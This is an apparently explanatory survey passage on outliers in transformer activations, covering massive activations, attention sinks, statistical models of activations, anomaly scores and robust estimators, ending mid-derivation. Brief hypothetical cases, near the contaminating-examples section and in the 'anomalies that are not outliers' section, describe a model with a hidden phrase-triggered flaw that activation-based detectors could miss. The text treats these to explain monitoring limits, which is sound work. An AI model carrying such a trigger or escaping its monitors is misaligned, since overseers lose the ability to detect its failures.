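# Outliers in models of neural network activations: robustness, rare anomalies and failure detection

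## Activations, latent representation models and anomaly scores

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of intermediate calculations. These calculations produce vectors, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers who want to know how a network works, or whether it is about to fail, often study these vectors as well as the output. They usually collect vectors from many inputs, fit a statistical model to them, and use the model to summarise what is typical or flag what is not. Outliers, which are values or whole vectors far from the bulk of the data, make both tasks harder. Some come from the network's ordinary operation and some from mistakes in the data. A few appear because the network is doing something unusual, and anyone watching for failures would want to keep those. The problem is much older than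 neural networks, and *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) traces formal definitions of "discordant observations" back to the nineteenth century.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most large language models are transformers, a neural network design introduced in 2017. Text enters a transformer as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each token and passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position on its own. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computations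 in both blocks.

Neither block replaces the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it on. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026),

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector at one token position after layer $\ell$, and the two $\Delta$ terms are the contributions of the attention block and the feed-forward block. This running sum is the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues take the picture from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021): at any depth, the residual stream is the token's embedding plus everything that the earlier layers have added. After the last layer the network rescales the vector and multiplies it by one more matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and it converts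 those scores into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a very large value that appears at layer 3 is still there at layer 20 unless a layer in between has cancelled it. Transformers produce such values in normal operation. The most extreme, called massive activations, occur in a few dimensions at a few token positions. In current designs, each block works on a normalised copy of the residual stream, in which the vector is divided by a measure of its overall size, so one enormous coordinate makes all the others small in that copy.

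An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer for one input or one token. For a language model, it is usually the residual stream at one token position after a chosen layer, so a thousand-token document yields a thousand activations per layer. For an image classifier, it is often the last vector before the class scores, with one per image. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, call these last-layer vectors "features", as is common in vision research, but the word means something quite different in work on sparse autoencoders.

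### Models of activations

A latent representation model is a statistical model that a researcher fits to a set of activations, either to describe their structure or to score how unusual one of them is. The simplest consists of a mean and a covariance matrix. Given activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each with $d$ dimensions,

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top$$

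The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each dimension, and the other entries record how pairs of dimensions vary together. A mean and covariance define a Gaussian distribution, whose samples form a single ellipsoidal cloud. In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) fit a Gaussian to the token activations of each layer separately. They acknowledge that activations do not always follow a Gaussian, but defend the choice because it requires the fewest assumptions beyond the mean and covariance. Activations in their networks have 768 dimensions, so each covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries to estimate.

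Principal component analysis (PCA) describes activations using a few directions chosen to capture most of the variation. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction along which the activations vary most; the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. Keeping only the first $k$ components lets an analyst approximate each activation with $k$ numbers. Ruff and colleagues note that the directions that maximise variance also minimise squared reconstruction error. This follows from Pythagoras' theorem, because the squared length of a centred activation is the sum of the squared lengths of the part the components capture and the part they miss. The total is fixed, so maximising the captured part minimises the error.

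Factor analysis starts from a story about where the data came from. It supposes that a few hidden variables $z$, the factors, generate each activation, with some noise on top:

$$x = \mu + \Lambda z + \varepsilon$$

The matrix $\Lambda$ holds the loadings, which give the effect of each factor on each dimension, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has its own variance in each dimension. If all the noise variances are equal, the model becomes probabilistic PCA. The difference matters when one dimension has a large variance and fluctuates independently of the others. Factor analysis can model that fluctuation as noise in a single dimension, whereas PCA will use a component to represent it.

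The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the newest of these models and the one that interpretability researchers use most to look for meaningful parts in activations. It has an encoder, which turns an activation into a list of $n$ numbers that are mostly zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard version as

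$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the vectors $b$ are learned offsets. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the absolute values of the entries of $z$, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. A variant called TopK instead keeps the $k$ largest entries of the encoder's output, sets the rest to zero, and trains on squared error alone.

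Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, called a feature of the SAE. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is an offset plus a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary can hold far more features than the activation has dimensions, and the largest that Gao and colleagues trained has 16 million. Unlike PCA, which describes every activation with the same few directions, an SAE can use different ones for each activation. Researchers hope that a feature will then correspond to something recognisable, such as a language or a topic.

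### Why large values dominate a fit

PCA and the SAE both minimise squared error, as does the mean, which is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the data. Squaring makes all three sensitive to outliers, because an error ten times larger adds a hundred times as much to the total. If ninety-nine errors have size 1 and one has size 10, the large error contributes 100 to the total, slightly more than the 99 from all the others combined.

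The pull on the fitted parameters depends on the slope of the squared error rather than its value. This slope grows in proportion to the error, so the pull has no upper limit. Moving one value out of a hundred by 1,000 moves the mean by 10. The variance changes more because it averages squared deviations. If all hundred values start at zero, the same change raises the variance from 0 to 9,900.

Minimising squared error is justified if deviations from the model follow a Gaussian, because it then selects the parameters under which the data are most probable. But a value ten standard deviations out practically never occurs under a Gaussian, so minimising squared error will worsen the fit to thousands of ordinary cases to bring one such value closer. Robust estimators are designed to prevent this by limiting how far a small share of arbitrary data can move a fit.

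The effect can be drastic with activations. Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent dimensions, 999 with a standard deviation of 1 and one with a standard deviation of 100. The total variance is 10,999, of which the large dimension contributes 10,000. PC1 points almost exactly along that dimension, explains 91% of the variance, and carries almost no information about the other 999. Rescaling helps in some cases. Before training, Gao and colleagues subtract from each activation vector the average of its own coordinates and scale the result to length 1, so that very long vectors no longer outweigh short ones. Within a single vector, however, a coordinate much larger than the rest still accounts for most of the length, and so for most of the potential squared error.

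### Describing the ordinary and scoring the unusual

Large deviations are usually a nuisance when a researcher uses a latent representation model to describe the ordinary structure of activations, which is one of its two uses. The directions and variances then need to reflect most of the data. If a few enormous values determine them, the model mainly describes those values.

The other use is to find unusual activations by giving each new one an anomaly score, which is higher the more unusual the activation is. The researcher fits the model to a trusted set of examples on which the network presumably behaves normally, then measures how poorly each new activation fits the model. Ruff and colleagues describe two common scores. One is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the model assigns to the activation. The other is the error that a model such as PCA or an autoencoder makes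 when reconstructing the activation.

The central problem with outliers in activations is that the same large deviation can be a nuisance when a model is meant to describe activations and the target when it is meant to score anomalies. The size of the deviation doesn't show which it is. Ruff and colleagues note that an extreme record in ordinary data may be a measurement error or a cancer patient who has survived for a remarkably long time. They add that some writers use "outlier" for noise to remove and "anomaly" for the case of interest, although the methods for finding the two are essentially the same. An anomaly, in the sense of a case produced by a process that one wants to detect, need not be an outlier. A network could misbehave while its activations stay within the usual range, and a score based on distance would then miss it.

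### The Mahalanobis distance

How far is "far"? Ordinary distance is a poor answer when the data spread much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the mean in units of the data's own spread in each direction:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

The formula is easier to read in terms of principal components. If $c_j$ is the deviation of $x$ from the mean along component $j$, and $\lambda_j$ is the variance along that component, then $d^2 = \sum_j c_j^2/\lambda_j$. A deviation of a given size therefore adds more to $d^2$ along a component with small variance than along one with large variance.

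Suppose two dimensions each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The data form a thin cloud along the diagonal, where the two coordinates are nearly equal. The variance is 1.9 along the diagonal and 0.1 across it.

Point A is at (2, 2), an ordinary distance of 2.83 from the mean. Since it lies on the diagonal, its squared Mahalanobis distance is 8/1.9, or 4.2, which gives a distance of 2.05. Point B is at (1, −1), only 1.41 from the mean, but it lies in the cloud's narrow direction, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 2/0.1, or 20, which gives a distance of 4.47. B is therefore half as far from the mean as A in ordinary distance but more than twice as far in Mahalanobis distance, which takes the shape of the cloud into account. If the data are Gaussian, about one point in eight lies at least as far out as A by Mahalanobis distance, and about one in 22,000 at least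 as far out as B. Checking the coordinates separately would miss B, because each is just one standard deviation from its mean and only their combination is unusual.

For a Gaussian model, the negative log-density of a point equals $d^2/2$ plus a constant, where $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance, so ranking cases by distance is the same as ranking them by improbability. Müller and Hein use the squared distance, which gives the same ranking. For image classifiers, they describe the usual setup, in which each class has its own mean, all classes share one covariance matrix, and the distance to the nearest class mean determines the score.

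The Mahalanobis distance also suits the residual stream because, unlike the size of a single coordinate, it does not change when the space is rotated, provided that the analyst recomputes the mean and covariance. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream's coordinate axes are in principle arbitrary, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the network's matrices to match, and get identical behaviour. However, the distance requires the inverse covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, which does not exist when there are too few activations to show variation in every direction. Even when the inverse exists, directions with tiny estimated variances can dominate the distance.

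### Measuring a detector

An anomaly score becomes a detector when every case scoring above a chosen threshold is flagged. The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the score separates anomalies from normal cases without fixing a threshold. With anomalies as the positive class, the true-positive rate is the share of anomalies that score above a given threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that do. The curve plots the first rate against the second as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, with ties counting half. For example, if three normal cases score 1, 2 and 4 and two anomalies score 3 and 5, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and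 perfect separation gives 1. Calling the normal class positive and reversing the sign of the score leaves the AUROC unchanged.

The false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate (FPR95) depends on which class is labelled positive. Müller and Hein follow the usual convention in research on out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data, and treat the normal class as positive. The threshold is set so that 95% of normal cases pass, and the FPR95 is the share of anomalies that also pass. Lower is better, so an FPR95 of 20% means that the detector misses one anomaly in five while wrongly rejecting 5% of normal cases. If anomalies were the positive class, the FPR95 would be the share of normal cases flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies.

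These quantities can differ greatly. Suppose 90% of anomalies score above every normal case and the other 10% have the same score distribution as normal cases. The AUROC is then 0.95. The FPR95 is 9.5% if normal cases are the positive class and 50% if anomalies are. The second figure is higher because catching 95% of anomalies requires catching half of those that score like normal cases, and a threshold low enough to do that also flags half of all normal cases.

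Neither the AUROC nor the FPR95 depends on how common anomalies are. This makes them convenient for comparing methods, but it can mislead anyone who plans to use one of those methods. If the same imaginary detector ran on a million inputs, a hundred of them anomalous, with the threshold that passes 95% of normal inputs, it would catch about 90 anomalies and raise about 50,000 false alarms.

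## Kinds of outliers in neural network activations

The table compares six kinds of outlier by what is extreme, how often it occurs and how much it reveals about the input. These kinds can overlap. For example, a massive activation also makes the vector that contains it very long.

| Kind | What is extreme | How often | Information about the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massive activation | One coordinate at one token position | A few per text, in nearly every text | Almost none |
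| Constant offset | The mean of one dimension | Every token | None in the mean, possibly some in the variation around it |
| Frequent-token dimension | One dimension of the last layer | Most inputs | Little |
| Heavy-tailed vector length | The length of a whole activation | A small share of activations | Depends on the cause |
| Contaminating example | A whole example, if anything | As often as collection errors occur | Yes, but the input does not belong in the data |
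| Rare genuine event | A whole example or a few of its tokens, if anything | Rarely | Yes |

### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "massive activations". The paper uses "activation" for a single coordinate rather than a whole vector. Under its working definition, an activation is massive if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median absolute value across all dimensions and token positions at that layer. In a short text given to LLaMA2-7B, an open-weight language model from Meta, at most four of about 40,000 values qualified. The largest was around 2,000, and the median was around 0.2.

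These large activations occur in fixed places. In LLaMA2-7B they lie in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. LLaMA2-13B has them only at the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B also has them at punctuation and at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of". Their size also hardly changes with the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so it carries almost no information about the content.

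Massive activations differ greatly in size between models. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, measured values of about 300 in Llama 3.1 8B and about 9,000 in Qwen2.5-7B. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that values in Gemma-3 exceeded the maximum of the 16-bit format float16 (about 65,500) and became infinities. Because small models show the same pattern at much lower values, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, drop the fixed threshold and look for the coordinate that is largest relative to the median.

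The measured size also depends on which token positions are sampled. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) found maximum values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. The Llama figure is roughly a tenth of what Raman and colleagues measured in a very similar model, probably because Li and Subramani collected activations only at chosen words. Llama's tokenizer inserts a special marker before the text, so no word occupies the first position. Qwen's tokenizer doesn't, so a chosen word can come first.

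Massive activations can dominate a fit if the sample includes them. Li and Subramani found that very few principal components explained 95% of the variance in the middle layers of Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia, and that this coincided with unusually large coordinates. Massive activations have nearly constant values where they occur, but they create a lot of variance because they are absent at most positions. For example, a dimension that equals 2,500 at one position per text and roughly 0 everywhere else has a very large variance across a dataset.

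### Constant offsets

A constant offset is a dimension whose mean is large relative to its variation, so the offset appears on every input. Suppose one dimension has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while the others have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A value of 20.3 in that dimension is extreme compared with the vector's other coordinates but typical for that dimension. Subtracting each dimension's mean removes the offset completely. The subtraction barely changes a massive activation, because it appears at only a few positions and the mean over all positions is therefore much smaller than the activation itself.

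The "channel-wise outliers" that Raman and colleagues studied come close to this definition. They counted a dimension if its mean was more than four standard deviations above the overall average and its standard deviation was below one third. In every model they examined, such dimensions first appeared after the normalisation step that precedes the first attention block. Normalisation ends by multiplying each dimension by a learned factor, and unusually large factors produced many of the outliers. The normalised copy that a block receives may therefore show more offsets than the residual stream.

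The network relies on these factors. Raman and colleagues measured this reliance in Llama 3.2 3B using perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely options. Replacing the most extreme factors with an average value raised perplexity from 7.8 to 11.4, while replacing the same number of randomly chosen factors raised it only to 7.9.

Massive activations usually don't occur in the dimensions that are large across many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues searched for such dimensions using a definition from Dettmers and colleagues (2022), which requires magnitudes above 6 at more than 6% of tokens and 25% of layers in nearly all texts. They found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which held a massive activation.

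### Last-layer dimensions that favour frequent tokens

Most outlier dimensions in the last layer are not extreme in earlier layers. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, ran eight models on 50,000 text fragments and ranked the absolute values of all last-layer coordinates. They call a dimension an outlier if its median value falls in the top 1% of that ranking, so it is extreme on at least half of all inputs. Each model had between 4 and 38 such dimensions out of several thousand.

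In five of the eight models, these dimensions raise the scores of common tokens such as "the" and "in". Pythia-12B has 36 of them. Setting all 36 to zero cut its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3% and increased the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When Macocco and colleagues instead kept the 36 and set the other 5,084 dimensions to zero, the model predicted just 195 different tokens but was still right 4.7% of the time, because common words appear so often.

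The outlier dimensions favour common tokens largely regardless of context. When Pythia-12B predicts "States", they still favour "the" about as strongly as when it predicts "the", but the remaining dimensions outweigh them. The outlier dimensions therefore act as a default guess. The model already predicted words like "the" too often after 500 training steps, but outlier dimensions did not become numerous until around step 3,000.

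Other models differ. OPT-13B and Gemma-9B lost almost no accuracy without their outlier dimensions. StableLM-12B lost a lot but showed no clear preference for frequent tokens. So knowing that a dimension has extreme values on most inputs isn't enough to tell what it does.

### Heavy-tailed vector lengths

An activation vector can be unusually long even when no single dimension stands out. If an activation had 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its length would almost always lie between 62 and 66, because large and small coordinates average out. Lengths are heavy-tailed when vectors several times longer than usual occur far more often than they would under this Gaussian model.

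Massive activations can make an activation vector unusually long. In LLaMA2-7B, two coordinates of 2,557 and −1,507 give the first token's vector a length of almost 3,000, whereas typical coordinate sizes imply lengths in the tens at ordinary positions. A vector can also be long because all its coordinates are larger by the same factor. Normalisation cancels that factor, so the next block receives nearly the same input as it would from a shorter vector, but a detector that measures distance from the mean may still flag the activation.

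### Contaminating examples and rare genuine events

A contaminating example is an item that does not belong in the data used to fit a model, such as a corrupted image or a French page in a corpus that should contain only English. Whether an item counts as contamination depends on the purpose of the data, since the French page would belong in a multilingual corpus.

A rare genuine event belongs in the data but hardly ever happens. For example, a language model might have a hidden flaw triggered by a phrase that occurs in 3 of 100,000 documents. A monitor should find those three documents, but in a statistical fit their activations may look just like those of three documents corrupted by a software bug, so someone has to examine the documents to tell the two cases apart. Neither rare genuine events nor corrupted examples have to be outliers, because both are defined by where an example came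 from rather than how extreme its activation is.

### How feed-forward blocks write massive activations

Researchers have worked out the mechanism behind massive activations in some detail. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced it in Llama 2 7B, where the second layer's feed-forward block writes the values. Such a block receives the normalised vector $\tilde h$ and computes

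$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h)\odot (W_{\text{up}}\tilde h)\big)$$

The block multiplies $\tilde h$ by two matrices, applies the function SiLU to one result, multiplies the two results entry by entry (the symbol $\odot$), and maps the product back to the residual stream. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. For the tokens that develop massive activations, the block therefore behaves as if SiLU were absent, and its output is a product of two linear functions of the same vector. In the few dimensions that become massive, one direction $s$ dominates this product, and the output in dimension $k$ is approximately

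$$\lambda_k\,(s^\top \tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta$$

where $s$ has length 1, $d$ is the number of dimensions, $\theta$ is the angle between $\tilde h$ and $s$, and $\lambda_k$ is a very large number, positive or negative, that depends on the weights. The right-hand side holds because normalisation gives $\tilde h$ the length $\sqrt d$. Doubling the cosine quadruples the output, so a token that points along $s$ gets an enormous value while most tokens get very little.

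The affected dimensions share nearly the same $s$, so they become massive together and in fixed proportion. Measurements by Sun, Chen and colleagues fit this well. The four largest values in one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. If the first two belong to one token and the last two to another, the ratio between the two dimensions is 1.69 for the first token and 1.68 for the second.

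In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) reported an even narrower trigger: a single coordinate of the feed-forward block's input, at a position fixed for each model, controls whether a massive activation appears. This would follow if $s$ pointed mostly along one coordinate.

Massive values then persist through the middle of the network, where blocks typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end, one or a few blocks add values similar in size to the massive values but opposite in sign. In Qwen2.5-7B, Raman and colleagues measured −9,057 in one coordinate in the early layers and +9,178 in the same coordinate near the end.

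### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. An attention block has several heads, each of which compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from every token up to that point. The head turns these scores into weights and uses them to average the tokens' value vectors. The weights must sum to one, so the head must distribute all the weight among the tokens even if no earlier token is relevant. The first token is a convenient place for this weight because every later token can attend to it.

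Massive activations make a token easy to recognise as a sink. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, the first token's vector has coordinates of 2,557 and −1,507. Normalisation scales the vector to length 64, which turns those two into about 55 and −32 and shrinks a coordinate of 0.2 to about 0.004. This leaves almost nothing specific to the token. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the result is a sparse vector that is nearly the same for every text, so its key is also nearly constant and the network can learn queries that match it.

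Sun, Chen and colleagues found that after massive activations appear, the attention scores of ordinary tokens are mostly negative, while those of tokens with massive activations are slightly positive. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so a modest gap is enough to concentrate attention on a token with a massive activation, called a sink. If 100 ordinary tokens each score −5 and the sink scores 1, the sink receives 80% of the weight. The head then outputs mostly the sink's value vector, which changes little from text to text, so the effect resembles adding a constant.

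### Artefact or function?

Removing a network's massive activations can severely damage its performance. Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive values in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear. Perplexity became infinite, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the same number of ordinary-sized values to zero did no harm. Replacing the massive values with their averages over many texts left accuracy at 69%, so the network depends on their presence but not on their small variations.

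Newer models that combine full attention with linear attention, which takes less compute, show a similar dependence. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 public models with up to 397 billion parameters and found large values just before the full-attention layers. In tests on six smaller models, zeroing the four largest first-token coordinates at the input to each full-attention layer reduced average accuracy over ten tasks from 51.6% to 29.4%.

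An experiment by Raman and colleagues seems to contradict these results. In Llama 3.2 3B, zeroing the massive values in the feed-forward block's output raised perplexity from 5.6 to over a million. Zeroing the large value one step earlier, just before the block's last matrix, raised it only to 6.2, although this also eliminated the massive output. They conclude that removing most massive activations is safe. However, in the example they print, the two largest outputs shrank from 328 and −303 to 24 and −22, both by a factor of about 13.6. Normalisation would restore much of the original pattern, so the network may have kept the values it needed at a smaller scale.

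These deletions cannot show that a network has to develop massive activations, because training may have made it depend on something that a differently designed network would not need. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that massive activations do depend on the design. They suppressed them by changing how the network normalises its activations, while attention sinks remained. They report that designers can suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text. Earlier, Sun, Chen and colleagues had added explicit constant keys and values to the attention blocks, and networks trained with these additions developed no massive activations.

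*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) defends the functional view with a different design. Vemula tested whether massive activations arise because one residual stream has to serve as both working memory and the store for the final answer. He split the stream into a scratch stream, which layers can overwrite, and a commitment stream, which they can only add to. The model reads its prediction from the commitment stream alone. Language models with 160 million and 290 million parameters still developed an outlier dimension in the commitment stream. In the larger model, the dimension's value at the first token was 3.4 times its average over all tokens, and a stronger penalty on writing to the stream raised this ratio to 4.7.

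Vemula concludes that networks rebuild the outlier wherever they read out their answer, which suggests that it has a function, but the evidence does not fully support this. Vemula acknowledges that the models are small and that each configuration was trained only once. In the standard 290-million-parameter model used for comparison, the outlier was no larger at the first token than elsewhere (a ratio of 1.01), so it looks more like a constant offset than a massive activation. The commitment stream also receives its content from the scratch stream through a map that starts out as an exact copy, and the outlier occupies the same dimension in both streams, so it may have been carried over rather than rebuilt.

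McClendon and colleagues followed massive activations through training and found that every run developed them, but that the choice of dimensions was accidental. Three training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed had no overlap in their three largest dimensions. Within one run, the eventual top three were settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Their share of the first token's squared length grew from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end of training.

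One possible function of a sink's large activations is to damp gradients during training. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights. These travel backwards through the network, and those from the many tokens that attend to a sink accumulate there. Normalisation divides the gradient by the overall size of the token's activation vector, so a large vector damps the accumulation. McClendon and colleagues confirmed this relation in a 51-million-parameter model. The damping depends on the size of the whole vector, and deleting the largest coordinate changed that size by only about 5%.

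Training settings also affect how large the values become. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, limits their growth. In the 51-million-parameter model, the peak was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay strength, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve the peak. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects them. McClendon and colleagues cite Park and colleagues (2025), who replaced Adam, the standard optimiser, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers. Other choices reduce the values without eliminating them. Vemula found that normalising queries and keys made the outlier dimension much smaller without worsening perplexity, and Su and colleagues greatly shrank the values in hybrid models by adding gates to the output of full attention.

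The extreme size of massive activations looks avoidable. A standard transformer seems to benefit from having somewhere to put surplus attention, and massive activations are one way to provide it, but networks can work without them if another component serves the same purpose.

### Outliers that are not anomalies, and anomalies that are not outliers

The first-token value of about 2,557 in LLaMA2-7B is more than 10,000 times the median and appears in every text. Any measure that compares coordinates with one another classes it as an outlier, but it is a sign of normal operation, and a detector that flagged it would flag every input.

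Suppose that on one input all the massive values dropped to 0.2. Thousands of other coordinates are about that size, so a search for large values would find nothing. Yet the one that is normally largest would be 18 standard deviations below its usual level, and the deletion experiments suggest that the model's output would be useless. The anomaly in this case is a missing outlier, which can be detected only by comparing the value with its values at the same position on earlier inputs.

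An abnormal computation can be even harder to detect. For example, a model might give wrong answers whenever a certain phrase appears, using the same internal directions it uses to write dialogue for a mistaken character in a story. If the reference data include stories, each activation can have ordinary coordinates, length and Mahalanobis distance. The activations are abnormal only because they occur in reply to a factual question. A detector that scores activations without considering the input would miss this, however accurately it estimated the mean and covariance.

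## How robust estimators limit the effect of large deviations

Robust estimators limit the effect of very large values on a fit, usually by giving distant points less weight. Statisticians measure an estimator's robustness by its influence function, which gives the effect of a single bad point, and its breakdown point, the smallest share of bad points that can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong.

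### The influence function and the breakdown point

Let $F$ be the distribution of the data and $T(F)$ the resulting estimate. The influence function gives the effect, per unit of added data, of mixing in a tiny share $\varepsilon$ of data at one point $x$:

$$\text{IF}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon P_x\big)-T(F)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $P_x$ is a distribution with all its mass at $x$. For the mean, this works out to $x-\mu$, which grows without limit. For the median $m$, it is $1/(2f(m))$ for every $x$ above the median and minus that for every $x$ below, where $f(m)$ is the density of the data at the median. For a standard Gaussian the value is 1.25, so a point at 3 moves the median exactly as much as a point at 3 million.

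The median limits the effect of large deviations, but it is more sensitive than the mean to ordinary variation near the centre. A point at 0.5 has an influence of 0.5 on the mean but 1.25 on the median. If the data are Gaussian, the sampling variance of the median is about 57% larger than that of the mean.

*Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017) defines the breakdown point as the smallest fraction of observations that must be replaced with arbitrary values to make an estimate useless. Davies and Gather trace the idea to Hampel in 1968, and the simpler finite-sample version to Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a mean and median of 3. Replacing the 5 with 5,000 raises the mean to 1,002 and leaves the median at 3. One bad value can move the mean by any amount, so its breakdown point is $1/n$, which approaches zero as the sample grows, while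 the median's is about one half.

A covariance estimate breaks down if its largest eigenvalue grows without limit (explosion) or its smallest shrinks to zero (implosion). Implosion matters for anomaly scores because directions with tiny estimated variances dominate the Mahalanobis distance.

### Squared error, Huber loss and the Student-t

Many estimators of a centre minimise a total penalty over the residuals, the differences between the data and the fit. The influence of a point is then proportional to the slope of the penalty at its residual. Three penalties show the range of possible behaviour, with $r$ as the residual in standard deviations:

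$$\rho_{\text{sq}}(r)=\tfrac12 r^2,\qquad
\rho_{\text{Huber}}(r)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 r^2 & |r|\le k\\ k|r|-\tfrac12k^2 & |r|>k\end{cases},\qquad
\rho_t(r)=\tfrac{\nu+1}{2}\log\!\Big(1+\tfrac{r^2}{\nu}\Big)$$

Squared error is a parabola, so its slope grows in proportion to the deviation $r$. The Huber loss is the same parabola near zero but becomes linear beyond a chosen threshold $k$, where its slope levels off at $k$. The third penalty is the negative log-likelihood of the Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the Gaussian. As its degrees of freedom, $\nu$, increase, the tails become lighter and the distribution approaches the Gaussian. The slope of this penalty rises to a peak at $r=\sqrt\nu$ and then falls back towards zero.

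| Residual | Slope, squared error | Slope, Huber ($k=1.5$) | Slope, Student-t ($\nu=4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.5 | 0.05 |

Statisticians call an influence that returns to zero "redescending". The Student-t penalty still rises with distance, but slowly. At 100 standard deviations it is 20, compared with 149 for Huber and 5,000 for squared error. A model fitted with the Student-t therefore still assigns a distant point a low probability, even though the point barely changes the fit. However, a flattening penalty is not convex, so the total penalty can have several local minima. If the data form two separate groups, the fit may settle on either, depending on where it starts.

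The rejection is also incomplete. In *Theoretical properties of Bayesian Student-t linear regression*, Gagnon and Hayashi (2023) show that as an outlier moves off to infinity, its direct effect on the coefficients fades, but it leaves a factor $\sigma^{\nu}$ in the posterior density, where $\sigma$ is the scale of the errors and $\nu$ is the degrees of freedom. This factor favours larger values of $\sigma$ and so increases the uncertainty of every coefficient. In a simulation with 20 points, one of them an outlier at infinity, the standard deviation of the slope was 0.045 with $\nu=4$, compared with 0.038 without the outlier. With $\nu=10$, it was 0.072, compared with 0.040. They suggest about 4 degrees of freedom for most purposes, because smaller values lose precision when the errors are Gaussian.

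### A Gaussian with a random scale

The multivariate Student-t has a construction that makes it easy to fit. Each observation first gets a random number $u$ from a gamma distribution with shape and rate both $\nu/2$, which has mean 1. The observation then comes from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma/u$, so a small $u$ produces an unusually wide Gaussian. Let $d$ be the dimension and $\delta$ the Mahalanobis distance of $x$ from $\mu$, computed with $\Sigma$. Multiplying the two densities and integrating over $u$ gives

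$$p(x)\;\propto\;\int_0^\infty u^{d/2}e^{-u\delta^2/2}\;u^{\nu/2-1}e^{-\nu u/2}\,du\;\propto\;\Big(1+\frac{\delta^2}{\nu}\Big)^{-(\nu+d)/2}$$

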